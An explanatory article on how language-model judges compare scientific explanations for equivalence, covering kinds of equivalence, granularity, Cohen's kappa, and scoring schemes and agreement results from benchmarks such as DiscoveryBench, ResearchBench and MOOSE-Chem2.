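# Language model judges of equivalence between scientific explanations

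## What would it mean for two scientific explanations to be equivalent?

A scientific explanation is an account of how or why something happens. In many fields, AI systems now produce explanations such as the biological pathway behind a disease, an equation that fits a set of measurements, a theory of how people choose between gambles, or a description of a circuit (a set of components inside a neural network that together carry out a task). To test such a system, researchers usually give it problems with known answers and compare its answer, the candidate explanation, with the known one, the reference explanation. Experts write most reference explanations, but some follow from a program or an equation that the researchers built.

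Expert readers are slow and expensive, so researchers who want to compare two scientific explanations increasingly give both to a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text, and ask it whether they have the same content. A language model used this way is called a judge. How well a judge does depends on what "the same" means, and the term has several reasonable definitions.

### Why comparing the words is not enough

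Isaac Newton published his *Principia* in Latin in 1687, and it was translated into English in 1729 and French in 1749. Weatherall (2018) notes in *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics* that each translation can hardly be called a new theory. The same explanation can be worded in any number of ways, even within a single language.

*From Reasoning to Learning* (He and Chen, 2025), a survey of how language models discover hypotheses, describes several earlier evaluations that compared words. DEER, a benchmark of 1,200 pairs of facts and rules that experts wrote on subjects from zoology to astronomy, scores a generated rule by matching its words to those of the expert's rule. A biomedical benchmark with 2,700 older hypotheses and 200 newer ones uses BLEU and ROUGE, which count shared words and short phrases. Such scores can rank a false explanation above a correct one. Suppose the reference is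 "the drug raises the level of the protein". The candidate "the drug lowers the level of the protein" differs from it by one word and is false. "Patients who take it end up with more of the protein" shares far fewer words with the reference but is correct.

Identical words can also carry different content. In He and Chen's example, an English reader of "Sam is a dragon" concludes that Sam is dangerous, while a reader of the same sentence in Chinese concludes that Sam brings good fortune and a bountiful harvest. Formal languages such as logic or program code avoid this problem because a solver can check two formulas mechanically. But a scientist who translates a sentence into logic loses much of its nuance and the background knowledge behind it. A language model judge is meant to automate the check while keeping the original sentences. But He and Chen call verdicts from language models, like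 those from people, costly, subjective and prone to inconsistency.

### Three kinds of equivalence

Two formulas are symbolically equivalent when valid algebra turns one into the other. For example, 1 − 1/(1+x) becomes x/(1+x) when written over a common denominator. Researchers often loosen the test by ignoring the values of fitted constants, the numbers a system tunes to its data. Under this looser test, 3x/(7+x) also counts as the same formula.

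Two explanations are behaviourally equivalent when they predict the same outputs for the same inputs. They don't have to be written as formulas. For example, one can take two theories of choice written in plain English and work out which gamble each predicts a person will choose. Behavioural equivalence is relative to a range of inputs, because two explanations may make the same predictions within one range and different predictions outside it.

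Two explanations are mechanistically equivalent when they give the same parts, activities and causal order between input and output, at a stated granularity. Granularity is the amount of detail in an explanation, from a one-line summary to a part-by-part account. *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a mechanism as a causal system whose parts work together, in a characteristic organisation, to produce an effect. The mechanism of a nerve impulse, for instance, includes the cell membrane, its channels, the ions on either side, and the order in which the channels open and close. A clinical trial may establish that a drug causes recovery, but that relation between input and output is not itself a mechanism.

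An example shows how the three differ. Suppose a reaction speeds up as the concentration x of some substance rises, but never beyond a maximum rate of 1. Two candidate formulas for the rate y are the fraction y = x/(1+x) and the exponential y = 1 − 2^(−x).

| x | Fraction, x/(1+x) | Exponential, 1 − 2^(−x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.875 |
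| 10 | 0.909 | 0.999 |

Suppose one explanation gives a rate as 1 − 2^(−x) and another gives it as x/(1 + x). Both rates rise from zero and level off toward 1, so the explanations match if the question is "what happens to the rate?" and the answer is "it saturates". But no algebra turns one equation into the other. An experimenter who measured only at x = 0 and x = 1 could not tell them apart, though at x = 10 they differ by about 0.09. The exponential also approaches the maximum faster. Each extra unit of x halves the remaining gap, so the rate passes 0.99 before x reaches 7, while the fraction reaches 0.99 only at x = 99.

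Whether the two describe the same mechanism is harder to settle. The fraction follows if molecules keep attaching to a fixed number of sites and leaving them again. The exponential follows if molecules land on the sites at random and never leave, with x now standing for the dose. A chemist who cares whether the binding is reversible will call these two mechanisms, but one who cares only that a limited number of sites fills up will call them one. *Beyond Equation Search* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar pair as two realisations of a single conjecture.

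None of the three kinds of equivalence guarantees the others, except that strictly equal formulas, constants included, give the same outputs wherever both are defined. Formulas with the same form but different constants can give different outputs. For example, x/(1+x) and x/(10+x) may well describe the same sites filling up, but at x = 1 the first gives 0.5 and the second gives about 0.09.

Two explanations can also share a formula but describe different things. Ecologists use the same fraction, apart from its constants, for a predator whose eating rate is limited by the time it takes to handle each catch, and no binding sites are involved. Weatherall gives a starker example. The mathematics of Brownian motion describes both a grain of pollen jostled in a fluid and the price of a share. Replacing "position" with "price" throughout turns one theory into the other, yet nobody thinks they are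 the same theory.

Philosophers of science have argued most over the remaining possibility, same behaviour and different mechanism. They call behavioural equivalence between theories empirical equivalence. Some philosophers of the early and middle twentieth century thought no other kind of equivalence was possible. If a theory is only a tool for prediction, or if only testable claims have meaning, then two theories with the same predictions have the same content. Most philosophers now reject this. According to *Respecting Boundaries* (2023), a paper on theoretical equivalence, the common view is that equal predictions are necessary but not sufficient for equivalence, because theories also make claims about what exists and what the laws are. The standard example is Bohmian mechanics, a version of quantum theory in which particles always have definite positions. It arguably makes exactly the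 same predictions as the textbook theory, in which particles never have definite positions.

Weatherall reports an argument by the philosopher John Norton that supports judging equivalence by predictions. Norton argues that if no possible evidence could separate two theories, they would have to be so closely related that we should either call them the same or prefer the one without superfluous structure. The argument has some force for the explanations in this field. The fraction and the exponential predict different results at high concentrations, and two rival mechanisms usually predict different results when someone removes a part. But the argument concerns all possible tests, and evaluators run only a few.

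Neural networks provide cases where the rival mechanisms are fully known. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six programs that decide whether ten given numbers are the numbers 1 to 10 in some order. Four sort the list and check the result. The other two count, using the fact that if the list contains no duplicates then nothing can be missing. From each program they made 100 neural networks that follow it. All 600 get at least 96% of cases right, so their behaviour is nearly the same. Sun and Toneva then compared the networks' internal activity, using a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how indistinguishable two groups of networks are. Networks built from the same program scored high. The average was 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, and 0.43 among the four sorting programs. The second figure seems about right for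 a pair like "sort upwards and check" and "sort downwards and check", which can count as one explanation or two depending on the level of detail.

### Granularity

Sun and Toneva define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other, where each interpretation includes a chosen level of abstraction. They argue that the notion fails without such a level, and the extreme cases support this. If we describe a network as a single box that turns inputs into outputs, every network with the same outputs fits the description, so mechanistic equivalence becomes the same as behavioural equivalence. If we specify every weight, the description fits only that network. Useful comparisons require someone to choose a level between these extremes.

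The same problem arises in physics, where Newtonian gravity can be formulated with either a gravitational field that pulls on bodies or a curved spacetime along which bodies move freely. Clark Glymour argued that the two formulations are not equivalent because several field descriptions correspond to a single curvature description, so translating back does not give a unique result. Weatherall replies that the theories are equivalent if we first choose to count those field descriptions as the same physical situation, and that otherwise Glymour is right.

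Differences in granularity do something else to the comparison: they make it lopsided. The statement y = x/(1+x) entails "the rate saturates". The statement "the rate saturates" does not entail y = x/(1+x), since the exponential would do just as well. Robertson and Wilson (2024), in *Levels of Explanation*, put the general point in terms of dependence: once the fine description is fixed the coarse one is fixed with it, and the reverse does not hold. (They add that such levels are cheap. Dropping a decimal place produces one, and nobody learns anything from it.)

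So "do these two explanations match?" can mean at least three different questions. Two explanations are equivalent if each entails the other. The candidate covers the reference if it entails the reference, whatever else it contains. The two are compatible if both could be true at once. The answers differ even in the toy example. If the reference is "the rate saturates", the fraction and the exponential both cover it, but neither is equivalent to it. If the reference is the fraction, "the rate saturates" is compatible with it but does not cover it, and the exponential is incompatible with it.

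The three relations also follow different rules. Equivalence works in both directions and is transitive, meaning that if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. Covering is also transitive but works in only one direction. Compatibility works in both directions but is not transitive, since both equations are compatible with "the rate saturates" but not with each other. An evaluator who wants to know about coverage but asks a judge about equivalence will therefore get verdicts that look erratic, even though they may be correct.

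Compatibility matters because explanations with almost no vocabulary in common can both be right. In Robertson and Wilson's example of a bushfire, "a lightning strike started it" and "a discarded match started it" are rival explanations. But "a lightning strike started it" and "climate change has made extreme weather more frequent" explain the fire at different levels, and fully understanding it requires both. A judge will misclassify the second pair if it treats every difference as a conflict, and the first pair if it ignores every difference.

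A more detailed explanation usually entails a less detailed one, but *Should Explanations Omit the Details?*, a paper in the philosophy of science, gives a counterexample. A conductor is annoyed because Bob coughed, and anyone's cough would have annoyed him. An explanation of this kind has two parts, a fact and a conditional that links the fact to the outcome. Adding detail to the fact makes it more informative, since "Bob coughed" entails "someone coughed", but adding detail to the "if" clause makes the conditional less informative, since "if someone coughs, the conductor is annoyed" entails "if Bob coughs, the conductor is annoyed" and not the other way round. As a result, neither "Bob coughed, and if Bob coughs the conductor is annoyed" nor "someone coughed, and if someone coughs the conductor is annoyed" entails the other. The first leaves out the effect of other people's coughs, and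 the second leaves out who coughed. Scientific explanations contain many such conditionals ("if this gene is silenced, growth stops"), so a candidate explanation with more detail than the reference may still not entail it.

Philosophers also disagree about how much detail a good explanation needs. Carl Craver has argued for including all the relevant detail. He considers the Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse only a sketch of a mechanism, because it includes a role for membrane channels that open and close but gives no account of the molecules that do the opening and closing. Critics cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia reply that leaving detail out can improve an explanation, or at least do it no harm. Since the experts disagree, a judge can't be expected to work out the right level of detail from the two texts, and whoever sets up the comparison has to state it.

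### Scoring the judge

Suppose experts have marked each pair of explanations in a set as equivalent or not. A judge's false acceptance rate is the share of non-equivalent pairs that it calls equivalent, and its false rejection rate is the share of equivalent pairs that it calls different. A lenient judge, one that tends to give more credit than experts do, has a high false acceptance rate.

Many evaluations report only the percentage of pairs on which the judge and the experts agree. This percentage can be high even when the judge does not distinguish equivalent explanations from non-equivalent ones. For example, if the experts label 90 of 100 pairs equivalent, a judge that labels every pair equivalent will agree with them on 90% of the pairs.

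Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, the share of pairs on which the two raters give the same verdict. The expected agreement, pₑ, is the share on which they would agree if their verdicts were independent. It equals the experts' share of "equivalent" verdicts times the judge's share, plus the same product for "different" verdicts. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and negative values mean agreement worse than chance. For the judge that accepts everything, pₒ is 0.9. The experts say "equivalent" 90% of the time and the judge always does, so pₑ is also 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and kappa is 0/0.1 = 0.

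The table sets this judge beside some others.

| Judge | Equivalent pairs in 100 | Agreement | False acceptance | False rejection | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90 | 90% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Wrong on a tenth of each kind of pair | 90 | 90% | 10% | 10% | 0.59 |
| Wrong on a tenth of each kind of pair | 50 | 90% | 10% | 10% | 0.80 |
| Lenient: accepts 20 of the 50 non-equivalent pairs | 50 | 80% | 40% | 0% | 0.60 |
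| Harsh: rejects 20 of the 50 equivalent pairs | 50 | 80% | 0% | 40% | 0.60 |

Kappa distinguishes the careful judge from the one that accepts everything, although both agree with the experts 90% of the time. But with the same error rates, the careful judge has a kappa of 0.59 on a lopsided set of pairs and 0.80 on a balanced one. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* traces it to sets in which one verdict is very common, or to a rater who strongly favours one verdict. Kappa can even fall below zero while agreement stays high, as in one of the scenarios in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*. For example, if the experts and the judge each reject five pairs in a hundred, with no pair rejected by both, they agree on 90 pairs and kappa is −0.05. Kappas from different benchmarks are therefore not directly comparable, and the usual verbal labels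 (0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement, for example) are conventions based on their inventors' opinions.

Kappa treats the two raters alike, so it measures how much they disagree but not in which direction. In the last two rows, the lenient judge accepts two of every five wrong explanations and the harsh judge accepts none, yet both have a kappa of 0.60. Readers need the two error rates to tell whether a judge is lenient.

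Another limitation of plain kappa is that it treats every disagreement as total, even when verdicts are grades instead of a yes or no. AgreeStat, a website on agreement statistics, gives the example of body weight. Two measurements that classify a person as "overweight" and "obese" are closer than two that classify the person as "underweight" and "obese", but plain kappa counts both pairs as full disagreements. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, addressed this by weighting each kind of disagreement according to how serious it is, with zero for agreement. Weighted kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the average weight observed to the average weight expected by chance. It gives raters partial credit for near misses while still correcting for chance.

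Suppose experts grade 100 candidates against their references and find 30 "different", 40 "partly the same" and 30 "the same". Two judges each give the three grades in those same numbers and match the experts on 60 candidates. The first judge's errors are all one step off, while the second's all confuse "different" with "the same". Unweighted kappa is 0.39 for both. If one-step errors get a weight of 1 and two-step errors a weight of 2, kappa is 0.52 for the first judge and 0.05 for the second. Squared weights, which are also common, give 0.67 and −0.33. Because the choice of weights alone can change the score this much on the same verdicts, a weighted kappa means little unless the weights are reported with it.

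Partial credit seems well suited to explanations, which often match in outline and differ in detail, but it assumes that the grades can be ordered on a single scale. An explanation can be partly right because it is less detailed than the reference, because it is more detailed, or because it has the same detail but gets one step wrong. It is not obvious that any of these is closer to being equivalent to the reference than the others.

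## How is a language model asked to compare two explanations?

In the simplest procedure, the judge sees both texts and answers yes or no. *HippoCamp* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that answer questions about the files on a personal computer, is a clear example from outside science. The judge sees only the question, the correct answer and the agent's answer. It is told to accept paraphrases and extra material that doesn't conflict with the correct answer, and to penalise the omission of key information. It returns a yes or a no and a whole number from 0 to 5.

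Under those instructions, the judge checks whether the candidate covers the reference, rather than whether the two are equivalent. If an evaluator only writes "do these match?", the judge could apply either test.

A yes-or-no verdict also throws away a lot. Most of the benchmarks below compare hypotheses, meaning proposed explanations or relationships, and one of them supplies a handy example: among men under 20, a product's popularity rises in proportion to age, while among men over 40 it falls with age. A candidate that gets the young men right and leaves out the older ones gets a no. So does a candidate about the wrong product. (Some evaluators instead give the judge a menu of published descriptions and ask which one fits.)

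### Grading on a scale

A scale can separate those two candidates if each grade has a fixed meaning. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) compares generated descriptions of the questions a language model tends to get wrong with descriptions of its known weaknesses. The judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, rates each pair as no match (1), weak (2), moderate (3), strong (4) or perfect (5). The final score is calculated by taking the highest rating for each known weakness across all the generated descriptions, then averaging those ratings. Other scales are shorter, such as a three-point scale for descriptions of circuits.

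With labels like "moderate match", the judge must still decide how much a missing condition matters compared with a wrong direction of effect, and the reader cannot tell which fault led to a 3. *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark for generating hypotheses, addresses the second problem by asking for six separate grades from 1 to 5. These grades can show that a model is good at grounding its hypotheses in the context it was given but poor at drawing new inferences from it, which an overall ranking would not show.

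Holistic grades are also noisy. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 judges each grade single answers ten times without a reference. At least one grade in five differed from the grade that the same judge gave most often. A reference may make grades more consistent, but it doesn't guarantee that the grade follows from what the judge noticed. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of how judges mark students' mathematics, describes cases in which the judge named the student's key error but still gave too high a mark.

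### Counting the points covered

Evaluators can leave less to the judge's discretion by listing what a good candidate must contain. In *ResearchBench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to extract the main hypothesis from each of 1,386 papers in 12 disciplines. The model under test gets the research question, some background and the two or three earlier papers that inspired the real hypothesis, and must write its own. The judge then grades this candidate using the extracted hypothesis as a reference, along with a summary of the reference's key points, usually three at most.

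| Score | Key points used nearly as in the reference | Extra points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Three, or all there are | None that are redundant, unhelpful or harmful |
| 4 | Three, or all there are | Some that are redundant, unhelpful or harmful |
| 3 | Two, with others missing | Ignored |
| 2 | One, with others missing | Ignored |
| 1 | None, though at least one appears in a different use | Ignored |
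| 0 | None appear at all | Ignored |

The steps between grades are uneven. If the reference has only one key point, a candidate that captures it scores 4 or 5. If the reference has two, a candidate that captures one scores 2, the same as for capturing one of three. Bad extra points lower the score by a single grade, and only for candidates that have everything else right. A harmless redundancy lowers it as much as a harmful addition. The judge also has to use its own knowledge of the discipline to decide whether an extra point is flawed, so the difference between a 4 and a 5 partly reflects an assessment of the science rather than of how well the explanations match.

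Liu and Yang's team divided the average grade by five to get a percentage. The ten models they tested, most of them from 2024, scored between 42.6% and 57.5%. The top score is an average grade of about 2.9, which could come from mostly 3s or from a mixture of perfect answers and failures. To find out what had gone wrong, the team had to examine 100 poor answers. Of these, 52% left out key elements, 27% combined the source ideas only superficially, and 13% were fluent but drifted away from the research question.

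Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MOOSE-Chem2*, wanted to grade much more detailed hypotheses, down to reagents and temperatures. Two chemists with PhD-level training wrote the references, based on 51 recent chemistry papers. The evaluation breaks each hypothesis into components, and the judge gives every component of the reference a score from 0 (the candidate doesn't recall it) to 3 (an exact match). With n components and scores s₁ to sₙ, there are two totals:

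soft recall = (number of components with s > 0) / n

hard recall = (s₁ + … + sₙ) / 3n

Suppose a reference has four components and the candidate scores 3, 1, 0 and 2 on them. Three of the four scores are above zero, so soft recall is 75%. The scores add up to 6 out of a possible 12, so hard recall is 50%. Soft recall measures how much of the reference the candidate covers at all, and hard recall also accounts for how closely the candidate matches it.

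Yang and colleagues' best method, which settles the general mechanism first and then works down to laboratory conditions, reached 40.4% soft recall and 23.0% hard recall. A simple search that added one detail at a time reached 16.6% and 9.9%. Multiplying hard recall by three and dividing by soft recall gives roughly the average score, out of 3, of the components that the candidate recalled at all. This average is 1.7 for the best method and 1.8 for the simple search, so the best method seems to have touched on far more of the reference without matching any given part of it more exactly.

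Neither kind of recall penalizes extra claims. One candidate in *MOOSE-Chem2* proposed running a reaction with azides at 95–105°C. The expert who reviewed it pointed out that azide reagents are prone to explode at high temperatures, but still preferred it to the other two candidates because its central idea matched the original paper. That judgement seems defensible, but under recall the dangerous temperature could never count against the candidate. If the reference includes a temperature, a wrong one scores 0, the same as leaving it out, and if the reference doesn't include one, the error has no effect on the score.

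A system can exploit recall scoring by listing more things. Another candidate in the same paper proposed a glass made from five amino acids, including tyrosine. The real material was a simpler peptide made of three tyrosines, written YYY in the standard one-letter code. A judge scoring recall could credit the tyrosine and would not penalize the other four amino acids.

Some evaluators deliberately do not penalize extra claims. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (2026) tests whether a system can identify the weaknesses of a research paper. The judge compares known and generated weaknesses in pairs, and the score is the share of known weaknesses that match at least one generated one. The paper rejects the opposite measure, precision (the share of generated weaknesses that match a known one), as unreliable. There is a good argument for that choice, since no list of a paper's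 weaknesses is complete and precision would penalize a system for finding a real flaw that nobody had listed. But under the chosen score, a system could generate fifty weaknesses, forty of them imaginary, without any penalty.

*AstaBench* (2025), a suite of tests for AI research agents, uses both approaches. To grade a table summarising the literature, a language model splits it into separate statements, and a judge measures recall by counting how many of the reference's statements follow from the candidate's. For long written answers, the suite scores coverage and precision separately, then averages them with two similar scores for the citations.

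### The hypothesis match score

The best-known procedure that splits up both explanations comes from *DiscoveryBench* (Majumder, Surana and colleagues, 2024), which has 264 tasks drawn from more than 20 published papers in fields such as sociology, biology and engineering. Each task supplies one or more datasets and a question to be answered with a hypothesis in plain English. *DiscoveryBench* treats a hypothesis as a set of sub-hypotheses, each with three parts. The context is the condition under which the claim holds ("men under 20"), the variables are the quantities involved, and the relationship is how the variables are connected ("rises in proportion to").

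The judge works in four steps, with a separate prompt for each.

1. It splits the reference and the candidate into sub-hypotheses and identifies the three parts of each one.
2. It takes a context from the candidate and a context from the reference and returns true or false for whether they mean the same. Sub-hypotheses whose contexts match become a pair.
3. For each pair, it returns the number of variables on each side and the number they share, allowing for paraphrase.
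4. For each pair, it chooses whether the candidate's relationship is very similar to the reference's, similar but more general, or different. These earn 100, 50 and 0.

The formula for the hypothesis match score (HMS) combines the results:

HMS = ctxF1 × (1/|M|) × Σ (varF1 × relacc)

The sum runs over M, the set of matched pairs, and |M| is the number of pairs. relacc is the relationship credit of 100, 50 or 0. The other two terms are F1 scores, which combine recall and precision in one number between 0 and 1. An F1 score is twice the number of shared items divided by the total number of items on both sides. If no contexts match, the score is 0.

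The reference in the product example has two sub-hypotheses, one for men under 20 and one for men over 40. Suppose a candidate contains only the sub-hypothesis "Among men under 20, the product is more popular with the older ones." The reference has two contexts and the candidate has one, which matches, so ctxF1 is 2 × 1 / (2 + 1) = 0.67. Both use the variables gender, age and popularity, so varF1 is 1. The relationship is right but vaguer than "in proportion to age", so it scores 50. The final score is 0.67 × 1 × 50 = 33. If the candidate had specified that popularity rises in proportion to age, the final score would have been 67.

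Unlike recall, this score falls when a false claim is added to a candidate. Suppose we add to the same vague candidate the claim that popularity rises with age among men over 40, which is the wrong direction. Both contexts now match, so ctxF1 is 1, but the average over the two pairs is (50 + 0) / 2, so the score drops from 33 to 25.

The scoring gives half credit when the candidate's relationship is broader than the reference's, but has no such option when it is more specific. A candidate that claims "a positive relationship" gets 50 when the reference has "a positive and linear relationship". If the two were swapped, the candidate would entail the reference, but the judge would have to choose between "very similar", which gets full marks, and "different", which gets none.

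Because the formula multiplies its terms, a zero on any term makes the whole score 0. A candidate with the right context and variables but the opposite relationship scores 0, the same as a candidate on an unrelated subject. *Agentics 2.0* (2026), which presents a framework for building AI agents, shows why it helps to publish the score for each term as well. Its best agent averaged 37.3 on 186 DiscoveryBench problems. The separate scores show that all the agents it tested were fairly good at finding the context and the variables but weak at finding the relationships, which lowered their overall scores.

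Splitting the explanations also gives the judge more chances to make mistakes. Even the small example takes six judgements: two to split the hypotheses, two to compare contexts, one for the variables and one for the relationship. If each were right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all six would be right only 74% of the time. An error in splitting the reference can change the candidate's score. If the judge splits the reference into three sub-hypotheses instead of two, ctxF1 falls to 0.5 and the vague candidate's score falls from 33 to 25.

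One way to check the judge is to submit the reference as the candidate too. It should score 100, and any lower score would be the judge's error.

### Who is judging in 2026

DiscoveryBench is still in use after more than two years, but the judge has changed. Majumder and colleagues used a preview version of GPT-4. Their best result was 24.5, from an agent that received its own match score as feedback between attempts, and no agent without that feedback scored above 16.3. *Agentics 2.0* used GPT-4o as the judge, and *Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 Mini. The rise from 24.5 to 37.3 therefore reflects some mixture of better agents and different judges.

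Xu and colleagues report 35.2 for the agent they trained, 34.7 for the open model Intern-S1-Pro and 26.9 for GPT-5 Mini. The gap between the first two is too small to be meaningful, since *AstaBench* gives a margin of about five points either way for scores of this size. The larger gap is also hard to interpret. The figures for GPT-5 Mini, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 match, to the decimal, those *AstaBench* published nine months earlier, so Xu and colleagues probably took them from there. *Agentics 2.0*, which follows the same protocol, says the default judge is GPT-4o. The table may therefore compare scores from two different judges.

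The score also doesn't show how the agent reached the candidate. *PersonaScienceBench* (2026), which turns the DiscoveryBench tasks into a collaboration between an agent and a simulated researcher, notes that the match score doesn't verify that the agent did its analysis correctly. The original DiscoveryBench results already gave reason for this caution. Llama-3 scored 11.5 when it had to guess the hypothesis from only a description of the dataset, and between 11.5 and 13.5 when it had the data but no feedback on its score.

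### The same answers under different rules

The procedure can change which of two candidate explanations ranks higher. The table applies three procedures to the example about the product, assuming the judge makes no mistakes and gives no credit for a reversed claim. The added false claims are all about other groups of people.

| Candidate | Match score (of 100) | Soft and hard recall | Key-point scale (of 5) |
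|---|---|---|---|
| Young men right, older men left out | 67 | 50% | 2 |
| Young men right, older men reversed | 50 | 50% | 2 |
| Both right | 100 | 100% | 5 |
| Both right, one false addition | 80 | 100% | 4 |
| Both right, five false additions | 44 | 100% | 4 |

The last candidate gets a perfect score under recall, but under the match score it ranks below a candidate that left out half the answer. Which ranking is better depends on the use. A chemist looking for ideas to test may not mind five bad suggestions alongside two good ones, but someone who needs to rely on the explanation as it stands will.

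Soft recall is also sensitive to slightly generous scoring in the second row. If the judge gives the reversed claim 1 out of 3 because it mentions the older men, hard recall rises to 67% and soft recall rises from 50% to 100%, even though half of the explanation's content is backwards.

The match score has the opposite problem. The five additions lower it because they are absent from the reference, and would lower it just as much if they were true. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) criticises reference-based judging for assuming that correctness and similarity to the reference are closely correlated. This assumption is reasonable when the task is to rediscover a documented finding, but much less so when a system may have found something new.

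*TruthInsightBench* (2026) awards 80% of the score for the quality of the evidence behind an agent's two best claims, and only a small part for agreement with a hidden reference. A new claim with good support can score as well as one that matches the reference, and a matching claim without a traceable chain of evidence scores poorly. This makes the judge's task harder, because it has to assess whether the executed results support the claim, which it can't do by comparing two texts.

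## How often do judges agree with experts on explanations in words?

Agreement depends heavily on the material. Cohen's kappa between judge and expert is 0.96 in one study of short medical answers, and about 0.33 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in a study of open-ended ones. In the most informative studies, judges check students' explanations against a list of ideas or match medical answers with a reference, and both tasks are close to comparing scientific explanations.

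### Explanations of evolution

Pan and Nehm (2025), in *Large Language Model and Traditional Machine Learning Scoring of Evolutionary Explanations*, used 1,000 undergraduates' explanations of evolutionary change. Experts had marked which of nine concepts each explanation contained. Six are scientific ideas, such as variation between individuals, and three are misconceptions: that traits appear because an organism needs them, that using or not using a body part changes what the offspring inherit, and that all the individuals in a population gradually acclimate. The experts' agreement (kappa) was above 0.81 for every concept before they settled their differences by discussion.

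Pan and Nehm gave the experts' scoring rules, without worked examples, to GPT-4o, several sizes of Meta's Llama 3 and 3.1, and Google's Gemma 2. They compared the results with those of EvoGrader, a classifier built for these questions. EvoGrader uses only the words an explanation contains, not their order, but its developers had trained and tested it on 10,270 explanations that people had scored.

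GPT-4o, the most accurate of the language models, made 703 errors in 9,000 verdicts (7.8%), while EvoGrader made 160 (1.8%). The Llama models did not get more accurate with size. One with 8 billion parameters averaged 84.7% accuracy and one with 405 billion averaged 80.5%.

| Concept | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o kappa | EvoGrader kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 99.8% | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Variation | 93.3% | 0.85 | 0.94 |
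| Limited resources | 94.0% | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Heritability | 95.0% | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Non-adaptive factors | 98.1% | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Differential survival | 85.0% | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Use and disuse (misconception) | 96.3% | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Need (misconception) | 87.5% | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Acclimation (misconception) | 83.0% | 0.37 | 0.85 |

Acclimation, differential survival and need account for roughly two thirds of GPT-4o's errors. The published figures for acclimation are consistent only if one of the two verdicts, "present" or "absent", covered about 10% of the explanations. That verdict was probably "present", since acclimation is a misconception. If so, a rough reconstruction would mean that the experts found acclimation in about 100 explanations and GPT-4o found it in about 210, of which about 140 were wrong.

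One published example shows the same pattern. A student explains how a plant came to contain a chemical that its ancestors lacked. The experts found four of the nine concepts in the text. GPT-4o found those four and added heritability, competition and acclimation. The student did write that plants with the mutation "would out-live the ancestral plants", which a generous reader could take for competition, but the experts did not count it.

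EvoGrader's lead should be discounted somewhat because it was trained on explanations scored under the same rules, and the 1,000 test explanations came from earlier studies with the same set of questions. Its perfect scores on two concepts raise the possibility that some of the test explanations were also in the training data, which the article does not rule out. EvoGrader did less well on other questions. *Comparing Human and Automated Evaluation of Open-Ended Student Responses* (2016) found that it credited students with more scientific ideas and fewer misconceptions than human raters did, sometimes when the answer did not address the question.

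Pan and Nehm gave a basic prompt to GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so their count of 703 errors is a poor guide to how current models would perform. A more elaborate prompt might not have helped much, though. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of setting up a judge on four sets of expert-graded material, two of them in biology. It measured the average gap between the judge's grade and the expert's, rescaled so that different grading scales could be compared. Putting the whole rubric in a single prompt worked best, cutting the gap by 9 to 25 percentage points relative to simpler baseline judges. Splitting the rubric into separate criteria and using software to search for better prompts both did consistently worse.

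The best RAND judge did at least as well as the non-expert human graders in a small pilot, at less than a thousandth of the cost. Matching non-experts is a modest achievement when the task is to grade specialist biology.

### Medical answers in French

In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues (2026) asked judges directly whether answers were equivalent. They had five small language models answer 100 open-ended questions in French, each with a reference answer. A physician specialising in neurovascular medicine then marked each of the 500 answers as equivalent to the reference or not. The judges' prompt defined a candidate answer as equivalent if it covered the essential expected information, even if it added or left out details, so the test measures coverage of the reference rather than equivalence to it.

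The physician accepted 150 answers and rejected 350. The error rates and kappas in the table follow from those counts and the paper's figures for each judge.

| Judge | Agreement | False acceptance | False rejection | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 76.6% | 4% | 68% | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.2% | 10% | 56% | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 77.6% | 13% | 44% | 0.45 |
| MedGemma-27B | 71.8% | 28% | 28% | 0.39 |
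| Phi-3.5-mini | 47.0% | 75% | 2% | 0.15 |
| Phi-3.5-mini after training | 71.4% | 25% | 37% | 0.36 |
| Always answers "different" | 70.0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |

The top three judges have similar agreement scores but are not interchangeable. GPT-5.1 rejected two thirds of the answers that the physician accepted, and its agreement was less than seven points above that of a judge that rejects everything. Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft, accepted nearly everything. Belmadani and colleagues trained it on 184 examples, first to imitate the given verdicts and then by reinforcement learning with a reward for each correct one. Its agreement rose from 47% to 71%, about the same as rejecting every answer, although its kappa is much better.

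Even so, the judges did better than measures of textual similarity. The best of those, ROUGE-L, had a correlation of 0.25 with the physician's verdicts, against 0.38 to 0.45 for the four larger judges. *MORQA* (2026) reports the same ordering for medical answers in English and Chinese.

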